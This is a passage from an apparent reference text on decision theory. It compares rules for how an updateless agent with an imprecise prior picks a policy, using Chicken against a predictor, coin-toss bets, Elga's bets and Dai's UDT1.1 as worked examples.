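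On both versions, an arbitrary choice constrains later ones. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss denies that rationality has any essentially diachronic norms, objects to Williams's theory, and proposes alternatives. An agent with only one choice to make does not need to settle this dispute.

Williams also imagines a "hyperplanner", who chooses one plan covering every possible situation before acting. He doesn't object to advising a hyperplanner to adopt one of the permissible plans, but he thinks the advice is useless to people because they can't form such plans. An updateless agent is very close to a hyperplanner, so in theory the advice suits it, although a real updateless agent might not be able to search billions of policies.

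### Does picking need a better reason?

Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, argues that a comparative relation between the alternatives justifies a choice. The best cans are equally good, and this relation justifies taking any of them. Alice's two policies don't stand in that relation. Boot (2009) asks what reason there could be for choosing one option over another if they are incomparable.

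Alice may have no reason to prefer the policy she picks to the others that remain, and picking it doesn't imply that she has one. She can still explain why she didn't take a policy that is worse than another under every distribution. Someone who demands more justification has to either name the policy she should have adopted or say that she is unjustified whatever she does, which would be hard to use as advice.

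Alice refused to settle on p = 0.07 because she had no grounds for preferring it to 0.2. Advocates of precise priors can make the more awkward objection that if she now dares for no reason, she seems no better off than someone who chose 0.07 for no reason. That person can at least use the prior to calculate that daring is best.

For this one decision, picking a precise prior is as arbitrary as picking a policy, but the prior would commit Alice to much more. At p = 0.07, she should pay 0.06 for a ticket worth 1 if the predictor is crazy, but refuse to pay 0.08. If the bonus for swerving rose to 0.4, she would have to swerve, since swerving would be worth −0.6 and always daring −0.7. Picking the policy of always daring commits her to none of these choices. *Winning isn't enough* makes the general point that a prior which rationalises an agent's decisions after the fact may have nothing to do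 with the beliefs the agent endorses. Alice's policy doesn't even determine a unique prior, because always daring is best at every p from 0.05 up to 0.10.

The strength of this reply depends on how many decisions p affects. If it affects only one, Alice could use 0.07 just to make up her mind and lose nothing, though she would be wrong to think the number was a reason for her choice.

### High stakes

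People don't mind if a shopper grabs the nearest can, but they reasonably expect a reason from someone who risks a head-on crash. Ullmann-Margalit's essay *Opting* starts from the idea that standard decision theory suits medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. Her big decisions are personal ones that transform whoever makes them. In *Difficult Choices* (2007), she argues that no choice is difficult in principle for rational choice theory, because an agent that maximises some value can at most find the calculation hard. But Alice has finished her calculations and still has no answer, so an imprecise prior can create a kind of difficulty that this theory doesn't allow for.

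High stakes are a good reason to think for longer before picking. If more thought narrowed p to between 0.15 and 0.30, Alice would have to swerve. Once she has done all the thinking she can, though, the size of the stakes doesn't favour either policy. If every payoff were multiplied by 1,000, always daring would still be better below p = 0.10 and worse above it. She can't avoid the choice by refusing to pick, since the predictor would respond to that too.

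Alice might still care that always daring has the worse downside. Williams suggests that Caprice could alone determine what is permissible, while further rules identify other faults, such as recklessness or too much caution. Always daring might then be permissible but reckless. If Alice minds being reckless, she has a reason to swerve and no longer needs to pick arbitrarily. This leaves open whether she ought to follow such a rule.

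Williams gives a medical example with more serious stakes. A patient is on the borderline between life and death. Giving no treatment is best if the patient is already dead, and an expensive, excellent treatment is best if the patient is alive. A cheap, mediocre treatment is best in neither case, so Caprice excludes it and the doctor must choose between the other two. Someone who thinks the doctor should be free to compromise has a reason to prefer maximality, which allows the cheap treatment as long as no other option or mixture of options is better in both cases.

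### One choice, made once

The simplest case is a single binding choice. Before the predictor moves, Alice signs a contract that commits her to one policy, with a penalty large enough to deter her from deviating. If the policy is always daring, the penalty for swerving must be more than 9, since swerving after a dare would otherwise get her −1 instead of −10. It doesn't matter how she chooses among the permissible policies. She could write "always dare" into the contract because it came first on her list.

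The high-stakes objection may lead Alice to think harder before she signs, and she may prefer a principled choice if she can find one. But she doesn't need a standing rule for selecting policies, because no later choice has to agree with this one. The predictor responds to the policy in the contract, and Alice can read what she signed when she has to act. Without a contract or any other record of her choice, she would have to work out her policy again after seeing the predictor's move, and she might pick differently.

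## Why must one choice hold in every situation the agent might face?

Suppose Alice has no record of her policy. When the predictor dares, she picks "always dare", but if it had swerved, she would have picked "always swerve". Both policies are permissible, but her responses together amount to her fourth policy, daring if the predictor dares and swerving if it swerves, which both decision rules exclude.

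The same thing can happen without a predictor. (Unless a source is named, the examples and figures in this section were calculated for this reference.) A bookmaker tosses a fair coin and then offers the agent one bet on a proposition X. On heads, the bet wins 15 if X is true and loses 10 if X is false. On tails, the payoffs are swapped. The coin toss is independent of X, and the agent's credal set contains every probability of X from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent sees how the coin lands before accepting or declining the bet, so it has four policies.

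| Policy | P(X) = 0.2 | P(X) = 0.5 | P(X) = 0.8 | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept whichever bet comes | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Accept only on heads | −2.5 | 1.25 | 5 | Yes |
| Accept only on tails | 5 | 1.25 | −2.5 | Yes |
| Refuse whichever bet comes | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Accepting only on tails is best when P(X) is below 0.4, accepting only on heads is best when it is above 0.6, and always accepting is best in between. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore allow all three policies. They rule out always refusing, because always accepting is worth 2.5 more under every distribution.

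The expected gain is 2.5 whatever the probability of X, because a fair coin decides which bet the agent is offered. Whether X is true or false, exactly one of the two bets would win, so an agent that accepts whichever bet it is offered has an even chance of winning 15 or losing 10.

Once the coin has landed, the heads bet and the tails bet are each worth anything from −5 to 10, depending on P(X). An agent that chooses afresh at that point can refuse on heads, because one permissible policy is to accept only on tails, and can refuse on tails, because another is to accept only on heads. If it would refuse in both cases, it is following the policy of refusing both bets, which the rules exclude.

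Under all three permissible policies, the agent accepts at least one of the bets. It may reject on heads or on tails, but not both. A list of permissible acts for each situation can't express this requirement, because it concerns the combination of acts.

Lukas has the same problem when he advises his friend about the donation. If he chooses again among the permissible policies after each finding, he might say "bad" after a positive finding, because always saying "bad" is permissible, and "good" after a negative one, because always saying "good" is permissible. He would then advise against the evidence every time, which under every distribution is worth 2 less than following it.

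### What does the mismatch cost?

The agent's loss can be hard to see in a single round, because only one bet is offered and an observer who watches the agent refuse on heads can't tell whether it would have accepted on tails. The loss is clearer over many rounds. An agent that plays a hundred rounds, each with its own coin and its own proposition, gains 250 on average if it accepts every bet, whichever propositions are true. If it refuses every bet, it gains nothing, though it could defend each refusal separately.

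However, picking afresh isn't always harmful. Suppose the agent draws one of the three permissible policies at random, with equal probability. Whether it draws before or after the toss, it has a 2/3 chance of accepting the bet it is offered, and its expected utility is about 1.67. Drawing after the toss creates some chance that it would refuse both bets, but also raises the chance that it would accept both, and these effects cancel out. The agent does worse if it leans towards refusing in both situations, for example because it habitually declines bets it is unsure about.

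They no longer cancel out when the payoff in one situation depends on what the agent would do in the other. In an example from LessWrong, someone shows the agent a coin toss and lets it choose between $10 and $20, but pays it nothing if a simulation shows it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. We can add an imprecise prior by having the agent bet on or against X instead. It wins 10 if it is right, and again gets nothing if its choice would have depended on the coin.

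Always betting on X and always betting against it are each worth between 2 and 8, depending on P(X), and both policies are permissible. The two policies that switch sides with the coin are worth 0. If the agent picks one of the permissible policies at random before the toss, it gets 5 on average, whatever P(X) is. If it picks at random after the toss, with no bias towards either bet, and the simulation picks independently, their picks differ half the time and the average falls to 2.5.

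### Two copies and one strategy

Wei Dai ran into a related problem with precise priors. His original theory, which he later called UDT1, chooses an output for the input at hand. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of giving output Y to input X as

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

The sum runs over the possible courses of events E, and U(E) is the utility of E. M, the agent's "mathematical intuition", gives the probability of E if the algorithm answers X with Y.

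Dai found a game in which this goes wrong and proposed a correction in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010). Two copies of the agent receive different inputs, 1 and 2, and each has to answer A or B. Each gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. Each copy's best answer depends on what the other will answer. Suppose each thinks the other equally likely to answer A or B. Both answers then have an expected value of $5, so if the copies break ties alphabetically, both answer A and get nothing.

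One participant in the forum discussion showed that UDT1 would win if it had a suitable mathematical intuition. Another replied that the algorithm has to arrive at such an intuition by a general method. If the designer writes it in for this particular game, the solution is the designer's rather than the algorithm's.

Dai's corrected version, UDT1.1, evaluates whole policies, as mappings from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, a mapping f is worth

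EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

The algorithm makes this calculation to find the best mapping, f\*, before using its input. It then returns the output f\* assigns to that input. In LessWrong's original example with $10 and $20, UDT1 may choose $10 if its prior suggests that it would choose $10 on the other side of the coin, while UDT1.1 always chooses $20.

In Dai's game, however, two mappings are tied for best. One answers 1 with A and 2 with B, and the other does the reverse. If each copy chose a different mapping, both could still answer A. McAllister refers to "the" mapping that maximises expected utility and doesn't discuss ties. A participant in the forum discussion describes UDT1.1 as using a lexicographic tie-breaker, which picks the tied mapping that comes first alphabetically. Both copies then choose the mapping that answers 1 with A and 2 with B. Alphabetical order failed when each copy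 applied it to its own two answers, but it works here because both copies apply it to the same list of mappings.

Some participants thought, with some reason, that tie-breaking was a technicality every decision theory needs and not the point of UDT1.1. If answering 1 with A and 2 with B paid slightly more than the reverse, there would be no tie, but UDT1 could still fail, because the copy with input 1 can't work out what A is worth without knowing the other copy's answer. Choosing a whole policy solves this problem, but it doesn't make the copies agree on a policy when several remain.

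Imprecise priors often leave several policies permissible, and these needn't be tied. In the coin example, comparing whole policies rules out refusing both bets and leaves three policies that differ in expected utility by as much as 7.5. The agent on heads and the agent on tails are like Dai's two copies, except that only one of them will exist. They have to settle on the same policy, and ruling out the same bad one doesn't ensure that they will.

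### Elga's bets

In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga used a similar pair of bets to argue that rational agents must have precise probabilities. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* sets out the argument and replies to it. The agent's probabilities for a hypothesis H range from 0.2 to 0.8. It can first take a bet that loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if H is false. Whatever it decides, it can then take a second bet, which wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if H is false. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of 5.

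Elga claims that a perfectly rational agent will accept at least one of the two bets if it knows about both in advance and doesn't change its mind about H in between. He thinks precise agents satisfy this principle, but no attractive rule for imprecise agents does. He concedes that he has no further argument for the principle and asks readers to vividly imagine someone who turns down both bets.

Chandler points out that the agent never gets to choose between taking both bets and taking neither. When the first bet is offered, the agent decides only about that bet, and its decision rules out one of those two outcomes before the second bet is offered. He adds that rationality doesn't require anyone to be able to commit to a sequence of acts in advance.

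This defence may work for an agent that chooses one act at a time, but it doesn't help an updateless agent, which compares whole policies. Taking both bets beats taking neither by 5 under every distribution, so an updateless agent can agree with Elga that refusing both is a mistake and still keep its credal set.

To avoid the mistake of refusing both bets, the agent only has to remember what it did. From time 0, maximality and E-admissibility allow it to take both bets, only the first, or only the second. Once it has refused the first bet, the only permissible policy left is to take the second, so it must accept. As long as it keeps to the permissible policies, it can't end up with neither bet, even if it picked an option at the first bet without any plan for the second.

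Memory doesn't help in the coin example. An agent offered the tails bet was never offered the heads bet, so it has no past refusal to remember. What it would have done on heads is a fact about its dispositions. All three policies are still permissible, and under one of them it refuses the tails bet.

Chandler proves that an agent following Γ-maximin, the rule that chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, will accept at least one of Elga's bets. The proof assumes that the agent remembers its first choice and is certain that it will choose rationally at the second, with the same beliefs about H. If it has taken the first bet, refusing the second could leave it with an expected utility as low as −5, whereas accepting guarantees 5. Because it foresees that it will accept, taking the first bet also guarantees 5, while refusing the first bet guarantees at most 0. Chandler also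 proves that E-admissibility and maximality, applied one step at a time, let an agent refuse both bets.

If the agent applies Γ-maximin after the toss in the coin example, it refuses whichever bet comes, because either bet could be worth as little as −5, while refusing is worth 0. It therefore follows the excluded policy, even though it isn't picking arbitrarily and applies the same rule on both sides of the coin. If it applies Γ-maximin to the four policies from time 0, it accepts whichever bet comes, since that policy is worth at least 2.5. So a deterministic rule isn't enough if the agent applies it to single acts.

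### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Winning isn't enough* suggests Dynamic Strong Maximality, a rule from Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen wants agents whose preferences leave some options incomparable to avoid sequences of actions that foreseeably leave them worse off. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. He calls it opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, whether or not its preferences would compel it to.

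At each choice, an agent that follows the rule goes through these steps:

1. It lists the plans still available, where a plan covers all its remaining choices.
2. It keeps the plans that are acceptable by its present preferences.
3. It discards any of these that was worse than another plan when both were available.
4. It picks any plan that remains and takes that plan's next step.

In Elga's example, the third step stops the agent from refusing both bets. After the agent has refused the first bet, its present preferences still allow it to refuse the second, because the second bet might be worth −5. But at the start, refusing both was worse than accepting both, so the agent discards that plan and accepts the second bet.

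Petersen argues that following the rule is enough to meet both standards, even when the agent is uncertain about what will happen. This guarantee applies only to the choices and events the agent believes lie ahead. An agent may do badly if it receives an offer to which it gave no probability, but so could an agent with complete preferences and the same mistaken belief.

Whether the rule covers the coin example depends on when the agent applies it. Refusing whichever bet is offered doesn't strictly pass up a sure gain, since an agent that accepts may lose 10. But if the agent compares plans at time 0 by their expected utility under every distribution, the rule excludes the plan of refusing both bets. An agent that picks a plan at time 0 and follows it will avoid that mistake.

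Now suppose the agent chooses again after the toss, or is only present after it. If the coin lands heads, the agent can refuse as part of the plan to accept only on tails. No other plan was better than that one under every distribution, and nothing the agent has done conflicts with it. If the coin lands tails, the agent can refuse as part of the plan to accept only on heads. On this reading, the rule permits both refusals because its third step compares the agent's plans with what was available earlier, not with what the agent would choose if the coin had landed the other way.

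A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* complained that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling". Trammelling is the gradual loss of incompleteness as an agent's past choices push it towards acting as if its preferences were complete. The commenter argued that if the agent picks a whole plan at the start, the loss happens immediately. Someone who wanted the agent to keep its options open may not like that. In the coin example, though, the agent has no past choices that could gradually narrow its options, so any narrowing has to happen at the start.

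### Sticking to a plan

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how certain preferences can lead a person to make a series of decisions that serves their larger concerns badly. The coin example involves only one decision, but it raises the same question of whether the agent will still follow a good plan when the time comes to act.

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* calls a plan rationally choosable if someone choosing among all the possible plans could rationally choose it, and rationally implementable if, at each point, the agent could rationally do what the plan requires. An agent that judges each bet after the toss can rationally implement the plan of refusing whichever bet comes, because it can rationally refuse on heads and can rationally refuse on tails. But that plan isn't rationally choosable. In Nesov's puzzle, paying Omega is rationally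 choosable from time 0, but an agent that updates can't rationally implement it.

One way to deal with such gaps is consistent planning, an idea from the economist Robert Strotz. The agent predicts what it would do later and chooses the best plan that it will actually follow. If it predicts that it will refuse whichever bet comes, it has few plans to choose from. Paying any fee below 2.5 for a contract that forces it to accept would then be worthwhile under every distribution in its credal set.

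A resolute agent doesn't need the contract, since having adopted a plan is its reason to carry it out, even where it could justify doing something else. After heads, the agent's own rule permits both accepting and refusing, so it can follow its plan without acting against its judgement. It therefore avoids Meacham's objection that resolving to follow a plan gains nothing for an agent that maximises expected utility at every step.

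Gustafsson (2022) argues against resolute choice in a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments*, a defense of the axioms of expected utility theory. A common objection is that an agent should only care about what it can still reach. After heads, what it would have done on tails can't affect anything, so it is hard to see why an abandoned plan for tails should bear on whether it takes the heads bet.

An updateless agent already rejects the principle behind this objection when it pays Omega on tails because of what happens on heads. Someone who finds the principle convincing has a reason not to be updateless, whether the prior is precise or imprecise. But they can't consistently accept updatelessness and then use the principle only against sticking to a pick.

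When an imprecise prior leaves several policies permissible, two agents with the same credal set and utility function can pick different ones. An agent that follows its pick is guided partly by a fact about its own history, which makes the imprecise case more like ordinary resoluteness.

An agent that updates can also let its plan guide it. In *Updating Preferences with Multiple Priors* (2007), the economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff study agents that follow Γ-maximin and, as they learn, apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions in the credal set. An agent selects which distributions to keep based on what it has learned, what options it had, and which plan it chose, so that the plan is still optimal under the distributions it keeps.

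An agent that chose to accept whichever bet comes could justify following that plan by revising its credal set after the coin lands. On heads it could keep only the distributions that give X a probability of at least 0.4, so that the heads bet is never worth less than 0. On tails it could keep only those that give X a probability of at most 0.6, and it would then accept in both cases. Someone who thinks that beliefs should depend only on evidence will object that the agent drops different distributions depending on how the coin lands, even though the coin reveals nothing about X. An updateless agent avoids this objection because it doesn't have to revise its credal set to justify following the plan. Both kinds of agent still need to know which plan they chose.

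### A record or a rule

An agent can know this in two ways. It can record its choice before the situations diverge and check the record in each one, or it can work out the policy again each time using a deterministic rule that gives the same answer in every situation.

A recorded pick can be as arbitrary as the one in Alice's contract, provided that the agent makes it before the toss and can read the record on both sides of the coin. McAllister notes that an algorithm that remembers its best mapping needs no further expected-utility calculations, and for an agent with an imprecise prior the memory also preserves the pick. A random pick works just as well if the agent makes the draw once and keeps the result. (In the coin example, though, deciding in advance to draw evenly among the three permissible policies would be a mistake, since this is worth only 1.67 and accepting whichever bet comes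 is worth 2.5.)

Sometimes an agent has no chance to record a choice beforehand. The agent in Nesov's puzzle hears about the game only after the coin has landed. In Dai's game, the copies receive their numbers before they learn what the game is. These agents are already in one of the situations when they have to find a policy, and a rule lets them find it without having picked one in advance.

The rule has to compare whole policies from time 0, because Γ-maximin went wrong when applied after the toss. It also has to use the same inputs in every situation. Alphabetical order would work in the coin example, but only if the agent writes the policies in the same notation after heads as after tails. If it listed the bet in front of it first in each case, it might put "accept this bet and refuse the other" at the top both times, and so choose a different policy after heads than after tails. The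 result would happen to be good, since the agent would accept whichever bet it was offered. But if "refuse this bet and accept the other" were at the top both times, the agent would refuse both bets.

A shared rule for picking at random has the same problem. A program that uses pseudo-random numbers makes the same pick in both situations if it starts from the same seed, but not if it takes the seed from the clock or from its latest observation. An agent that has an hour to search on heads and a minute on tails may also stop at different policies, even though it follows the same procedure. It could prevent this by fixing the length of the search in advance, but it would then ignore policies that it had time to find. The mismatch would be harder to prevent if one situation led the agent to think of a hypothesis that didn't occur to it in the other.

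For coordination alone, alphabetical order works just as well as a rule with a better justification, such as caution about the worst case. But if the agent follows one well-justified rule on heads and a different one on tails, it can still refuse both bets.

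## Which rules could select one policy?

Alphabetical order would give Alice the same policy in every situation, but no reason to think well of it. Decision theorists have proposed selection rules that come with a rationale, and she can apply them to whole policies from time 0. (Figures without a named source are calculations made for this reference.)

Her credal set again contains every p from 0.05 to 0.30, and the predictor foresees what she will actually do. Always daring is worth between −0.5 and −3, depending on p. Swerving only at a dare, called "swerving" below, is worth −1 for every p. Most of these rules leave swerving tied with always swerving, unless there is some chance that the predictor swerves by mistake.

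### Preparing for the worst

Γ-maximin chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. The lowest value is −3 for always daring and −1 for swerving, so Alice swerves.

Troffaes motivates Γ-maximin with a game against nature. The rule would be the agent's best strategy if nature picked the distribution in the credal set that minimised the agent's expected gain. But nature doesn't pick distributions to hurt the agent. The normal predictor does respond to Alice, but her payoffs already take its responses into account, and nobody sets p to hurt her.

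A better defence is that the rule gives Alice a guarantee. If she swerves, her expected utility is −1 whichever distribution is right. In 2010 the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and David Schmeidler turned this thought into a derivation. They start with an incomplete ranking, which puts one option above another only when every distribution agrees. Since the agent has to choose anyway, they add a second ranking that is complete. Two requirements link the rankings, alongside some standard conditions:

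- The second ranking keeps every verdict of the first.
- If the first ranking doesn't put an uncertain option at least as high as some sure amount, the second favours the sure amount.

Suppose an option's lowest expected utility is m. Under every distribution, the option is at least as good as getting m for certain, so the second ranking also places it at least that high. For any sure amount above m, the option is worse under at least one distribution, so the second ranking favours the sure amount. The second ranking must therefore treat the option as exactly as good as m for certain, which means it compares options by their lowest expected utilities. Alice's case is especially simple because swerving gives her a sure −1. The caution comes from the second requirement, which someone can reject if they don't think a sure amount should be favoured when the distributions disagree.

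Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, has built a research programme on this rule. She developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel for agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. A hypothesis may therefore be a set of distributions, and the agent maximises its lowest expected utility across that set.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies a related problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms. Each arm has its own credal set over outcomes, initially unknown to the agent. In each round the agent chooses an arm and an adversary chooses a distribution from that arm's set. Kosoy measures the agent's performance against the value of this game and, for certain classes of hypotheses, proves a limit on how far her algorithm can fall short. Such a proof needs a single target to measure against,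 so it can use Γ-maximin but not a rule that only gives a list of permissible arms.

Infra-Bayesianism also has a way of updating that can preserve the agent's choice from time 0. For each distribution, the agent keeps track of the expected utility from situations it now knows did not arise. This helps with the bookmaker who tosses a coin and then offers one of two bets on X. An agent that applies ordinary Γ-maximin after heads refuses, because the heads bet could be worth −5. If the agent had planned to accept on tails and counts that bet too, accepting on heads gives it 2.5 under every distribution, while refusing could give it as little as −2.5, so it accepts. But if it had planned to refuse on tails, the same calculation would lead it to refuse on heads, so the update preserves a good policy only if the agent has already found one from time 0.

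Γ-maximin can be too cautious. Suppose Alice's credal set ran from p = 0.01 to p = 0.11. Always daring would be worth between −0.1 and −1.1, and she would still swerve. She would give up a possible advantage of 0.9 to avoid doing worse by at most 0.1.

The rule is also sensitive to things that have nothing to do with the choice. Suppose Alice has the original credal set but also owns a ticket that pays 10 if the predictor is crazy. Always daring is then worth exactly 0 at every p, while swerving is worth between −0.5 and 2, so she switches to daring, even though the ticket adds the same amount to both policies under every distribution. This is awkward for an updateless agent because its policy covers everything it might ever do, so it can't easily set aside its other uncertain prospects and consider one game alone.

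A third complaint concerns sequences of decisions. According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued for E-admissibility over maximin in such problems. *Choosing from a point of view* (Pettigrew 2025) gives a simple example with a tennis player called Paolini. One bookmaker charges £1 for a bet that pays £3 if she wins, and another charges £1 for a bet that pays £3 if she loses. Buying both guarantees a profit of £1. But if her chance of winning could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet's expected value could be as low as −£0.40, so an agent that applies Γ-maximin to each bet separately declines both. An agent that compares all four combinations of buying and declining from time 0 buys both. This complaint therefore has little force against an updateless agent, unlike the one about the ticket.

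### Security as a second test

Levi also considers worst cases, but only among options that are already E-admissible. In its simplest form, his second test compares each option's worst possible outcome, which he calls its security level. Both of Alice's policies are E-admissible. Always daring could end in a crash worth −10, while swerving can't end in anything worse than −1, so she swerves.

Levi's tests and Γ-maximin give different answers in the earlier choice among f, g and h, where P(X) lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and the agent has no coin. Policy f pays 10 if X is true, g pays 10 if X is false, and h pays 4 for certain. Γ-maximin selects h because f and g could each have an expected payoff as low as 2. Levi rules out h because no distribution makes it best, and he uses security only to choose among the options that remain.

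The order of the tests makes the agent's choice depend on what else is available. Suppose f pays 0.1 rather than nothing when X is false. Offered only f and h, Levi's agent takes h, which is E-admissible and has the better security level. If g is also available, h is no longer E-admissible, and the agent switches to f because f's worst outcome is 0.1 instead of 0. This rule will coordinate an updateless agent's choices only if the agent has the same list of policies in every situation it might face.

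### Regret and optimism

Minimax regret compares a policy with the best alternative under each distribution. The policy's regret is its largest shortfall:

R(σ) = max_P [max_σ′ U_P(σ′) − U_P(σ)]

The agent chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Swerving falls short of the best policy by at most 0.5 (at p = 0.05), and always daring by at most 2 (at p = 0.30). Alice therefore swerves, but for a different reason than under Γ-maximin. If p ran from 0.01 to 0.11, she would dare, because the largest shortfall would be 0.1 for daring and 0.9 for swerving. The ticket makes no difference because it cancels out of every comparison.

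If Alice may toss a coin whose outcome the predictor foresees, minimax regret favours daring with probability 1/5. This policy falls short of the best one by 0.4 at each end of the interval, while never daring falls short by as much as 0.5.

Regret depends on which policies are available. Suppose Alice could also dare while demanding compensation, which would get her 3 from the normal predictor and −22 from the crazy one. This third policy is worth 1.75 at p = 0.05 and −4.5 at p = 0.30. Its regret is 3.5, so she doesn't choose it. But adding it raises the regret of swerving to 2.75 and the regret of always daring to only 2.25, so she now dares. It's hard to see why an option she rejects should make daring better than swerving.

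The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities, with weight α on the lowest and 1 − α on the highest. Always daring then scores −0.5 − 2.5α and swerving scores −1, so Alice dares if α is below 0.2 and swerves if it is above. The rule is the same as Γ-maximin when α = 1. When α = 0, only the best case counts, so Alice dares; Troffaes calls this rule Γ-maximax.

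Hurwicz's rule is appealing if one thinks pessimism is an attitude people may have to different degrees. But Alice holds a credal set because she had no grounds for a particular p, and now she needs a particular α. She dares if α is 0.19 and swerves if it is 0.21. An advocate can answer that α describes Alice's attitude, so it doesn't need evidence as p does. This works if Alice already has a settled attitude. If she has to make one up, she has only replaced an arbitrary choice of p with an arbitrary choice of α.

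### Averaging, counting and staying put

Alice could also act on the distribution in the middle of her credal set. Pettigrew (2023) defines this rule in *On choosing how to choose* for cases where a probability lies in an interval. The midpoint of Alice's interval is p = 0.175, where always daring is worth −1.75, so she swerves. Defenders can point out that the midpoint favours neither end and minimises the largest possible error in p. Pettigrew notes that the rule isn't popular among those who favour imprecise credences, because an agent that uses it behaves, for practical purposes, as if it had a precise prior.

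A related rule compares policies by the share of the credal set on which each is better. Always daring is better when p is below 0.10, which is 20% of the interval, and swerving is better on the other 80%.

Both rules depend on how Alice describes her uncertainty. Suppose she describes it as "one predictor in n is crazy". Her interval for n then runs from 3⅓ to 20, and always daring is better when n is above 10, which is 60% of the interval. Counting now favours daring, and so does the midpoint, n = 11⅔ or p ≈ 0.086. The credal set is the same under both descriptions. To work out what share of the set favours a policy, she needs a measure over the set, and if she had grounds for one, she could have used it to average the distributions in the first place.

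The economist Truman Bewley suggested a rule that needs no numbers beyond the credal set. Under his principle of inertia, an agent keeps its current plan unless an alternative is better under every distribution. Alice therefore keeps her plan, whether it was to dare or to swerve, because swerving isn't better at p = 0.05 and daring isn't better at p = 0.30.

Inertia gives an agent that has already recorded its choice of policy a reason to keep it. It helps less at time 0, when the agent may have no plan to keep. Two agents with the same values and beliefs could then adopt different policies because each happened to think of a different one first.

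### Letting hypotheses bargain

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Abram Demski suggests that the agent could treat hypotheses as parties that bargain over its policy, instead of weighing them by fixed probabilities. He credits Scott Garrabrant and a researcher known as Diffractor for the idea. The Nash bargaining solution picks the outcome with the highest product of the parties' gains. Each party's gain is how much better it does than it would without an agreement.

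In Demski's example, Omega approaches the agent five times about a single coin toss. The agent starts with $500. Each time it agrees to pay, it loses $100 if the coin landed tails and gains $10,000 if it landed heads. Demski assumes that both branches would end with nothing if they failed to reach an agreement with each other, so the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches.

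| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Under bargaining, the best policy is to pay twice, because each further payment takes a larger share of what is left in the tails branch. An ordinary updateless agent with a fair-coin prior pays all five times, because each payment is as good a deal as the last.

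Demski thinks a fixed prior over hypotheses can justify the outcome of such a bargain, though that prior might no longer give heads and tails equal weight for a fair coin. In this example the weights would have to be extreme. If utility is linear in money, paying exactly twice can be best only if heads has a probability of 1/101, and then any number of payments is equally good.

He hopes that bargaining could also deal with Lizard World, the hypothesis that lizards reward agents for turning Omega down. The supposed reward is so large that it can dominate an expected utility calculation. A fair bargain might let the agent mostly ignore hypotheses whose demands are too large.

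Demski calls the idea hand-wavy, and its result depends heavily on what happens if the branches reach no agreement. If the agent then kept its $500 in both branches, any payment would leave the tails branch worse off, so that branch would have no reason to agree to one. Demski acknowledges this loss and imagines that paying Omega is part of a larger bargain. He leaves spelling out a sensible version as an open problem.

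In Chicken, the two parties could be the hypothesis that the predictor is normal and the hypothesis that it is crazy. If a failure to agree means a crash in both cases, always daring gives them gains of 10 and 0, for a product of 0. Swerving gives each a gain of 9, for a product of 81, so Alice swerves. The calculation doesn't use the credal set, so an agent that can't narrow p down can still apply it, but Alice would swerve even if she knew that only one predictor in a million was crazy. Giving the hypotheses bargaining power in proportion to their probabilities wouldn't change her choice, because any positive weight on the crazy hypothesis keeps the product for daring at zero.

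### The verdicts compared

The rules mostly agree about Alice's original credal set, because only a fifth of the interval favours daring and the possible losses from daring are larger. They disagree much more if p runs from 0.01 to 0.11.

| Rule | What it compares, for p from 0.05 to 0.30 (always dare; swerve) | Choice for p from 0.05 to 0.30 | Choice for p from 0.01 to 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Lowest expected utility: −3; −1 | Swerve | Swerve |
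| E-admissibility, then security | Worst outcome: −10; −1 | Swerve | Swerve |
| Minimax regret | Largest shortfall: 2; 0.5 | Swerve | Dare |
| Hurwicz, weight α on the worst case | −0.5 − 2.5α; −1 | Dare if α is below 0.2 | Dare if α is below 0.9 |
| Midpoint prior | Expected utility at p = 0.175: −1.75; −1 | Swerve | Dare |
| Share of priors, spread evenly over p | 20%; 80% | Swerve | Dare |
| Share of priors, spread evenly over n | 60%; 40% | Dare | Dare |
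| Bargaining, with a crash if there is no agreement | Product of gains: 0; 81 | Swerve | Swerve |
| Inertia | Whether either is better throughout: no; no | Whatever she planned | Whatever she planned |

The rules also lead to different advice from Lukas to his friend. The value v of each $1,000 donated lies between −10 and 10, and following the evidence is worth v + 1. Under Γ-maximin, Lukas says "bad" whatever he finds, because this guarantees 0 and every other policy could be worth less than −4. Under minimax regret, he follows the evidence, which is worth at most 9 less than the best policy for the true v. He also follows the evidence if he acts on the midpoint, v = 0.

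These disagreements arise even when an agent applies the rules correctly, because they reflect different views about how much caution is reasonable and whether to be cautious about outcomes, expected utilities or missed opportunities.

### Does maximality ignore too much?

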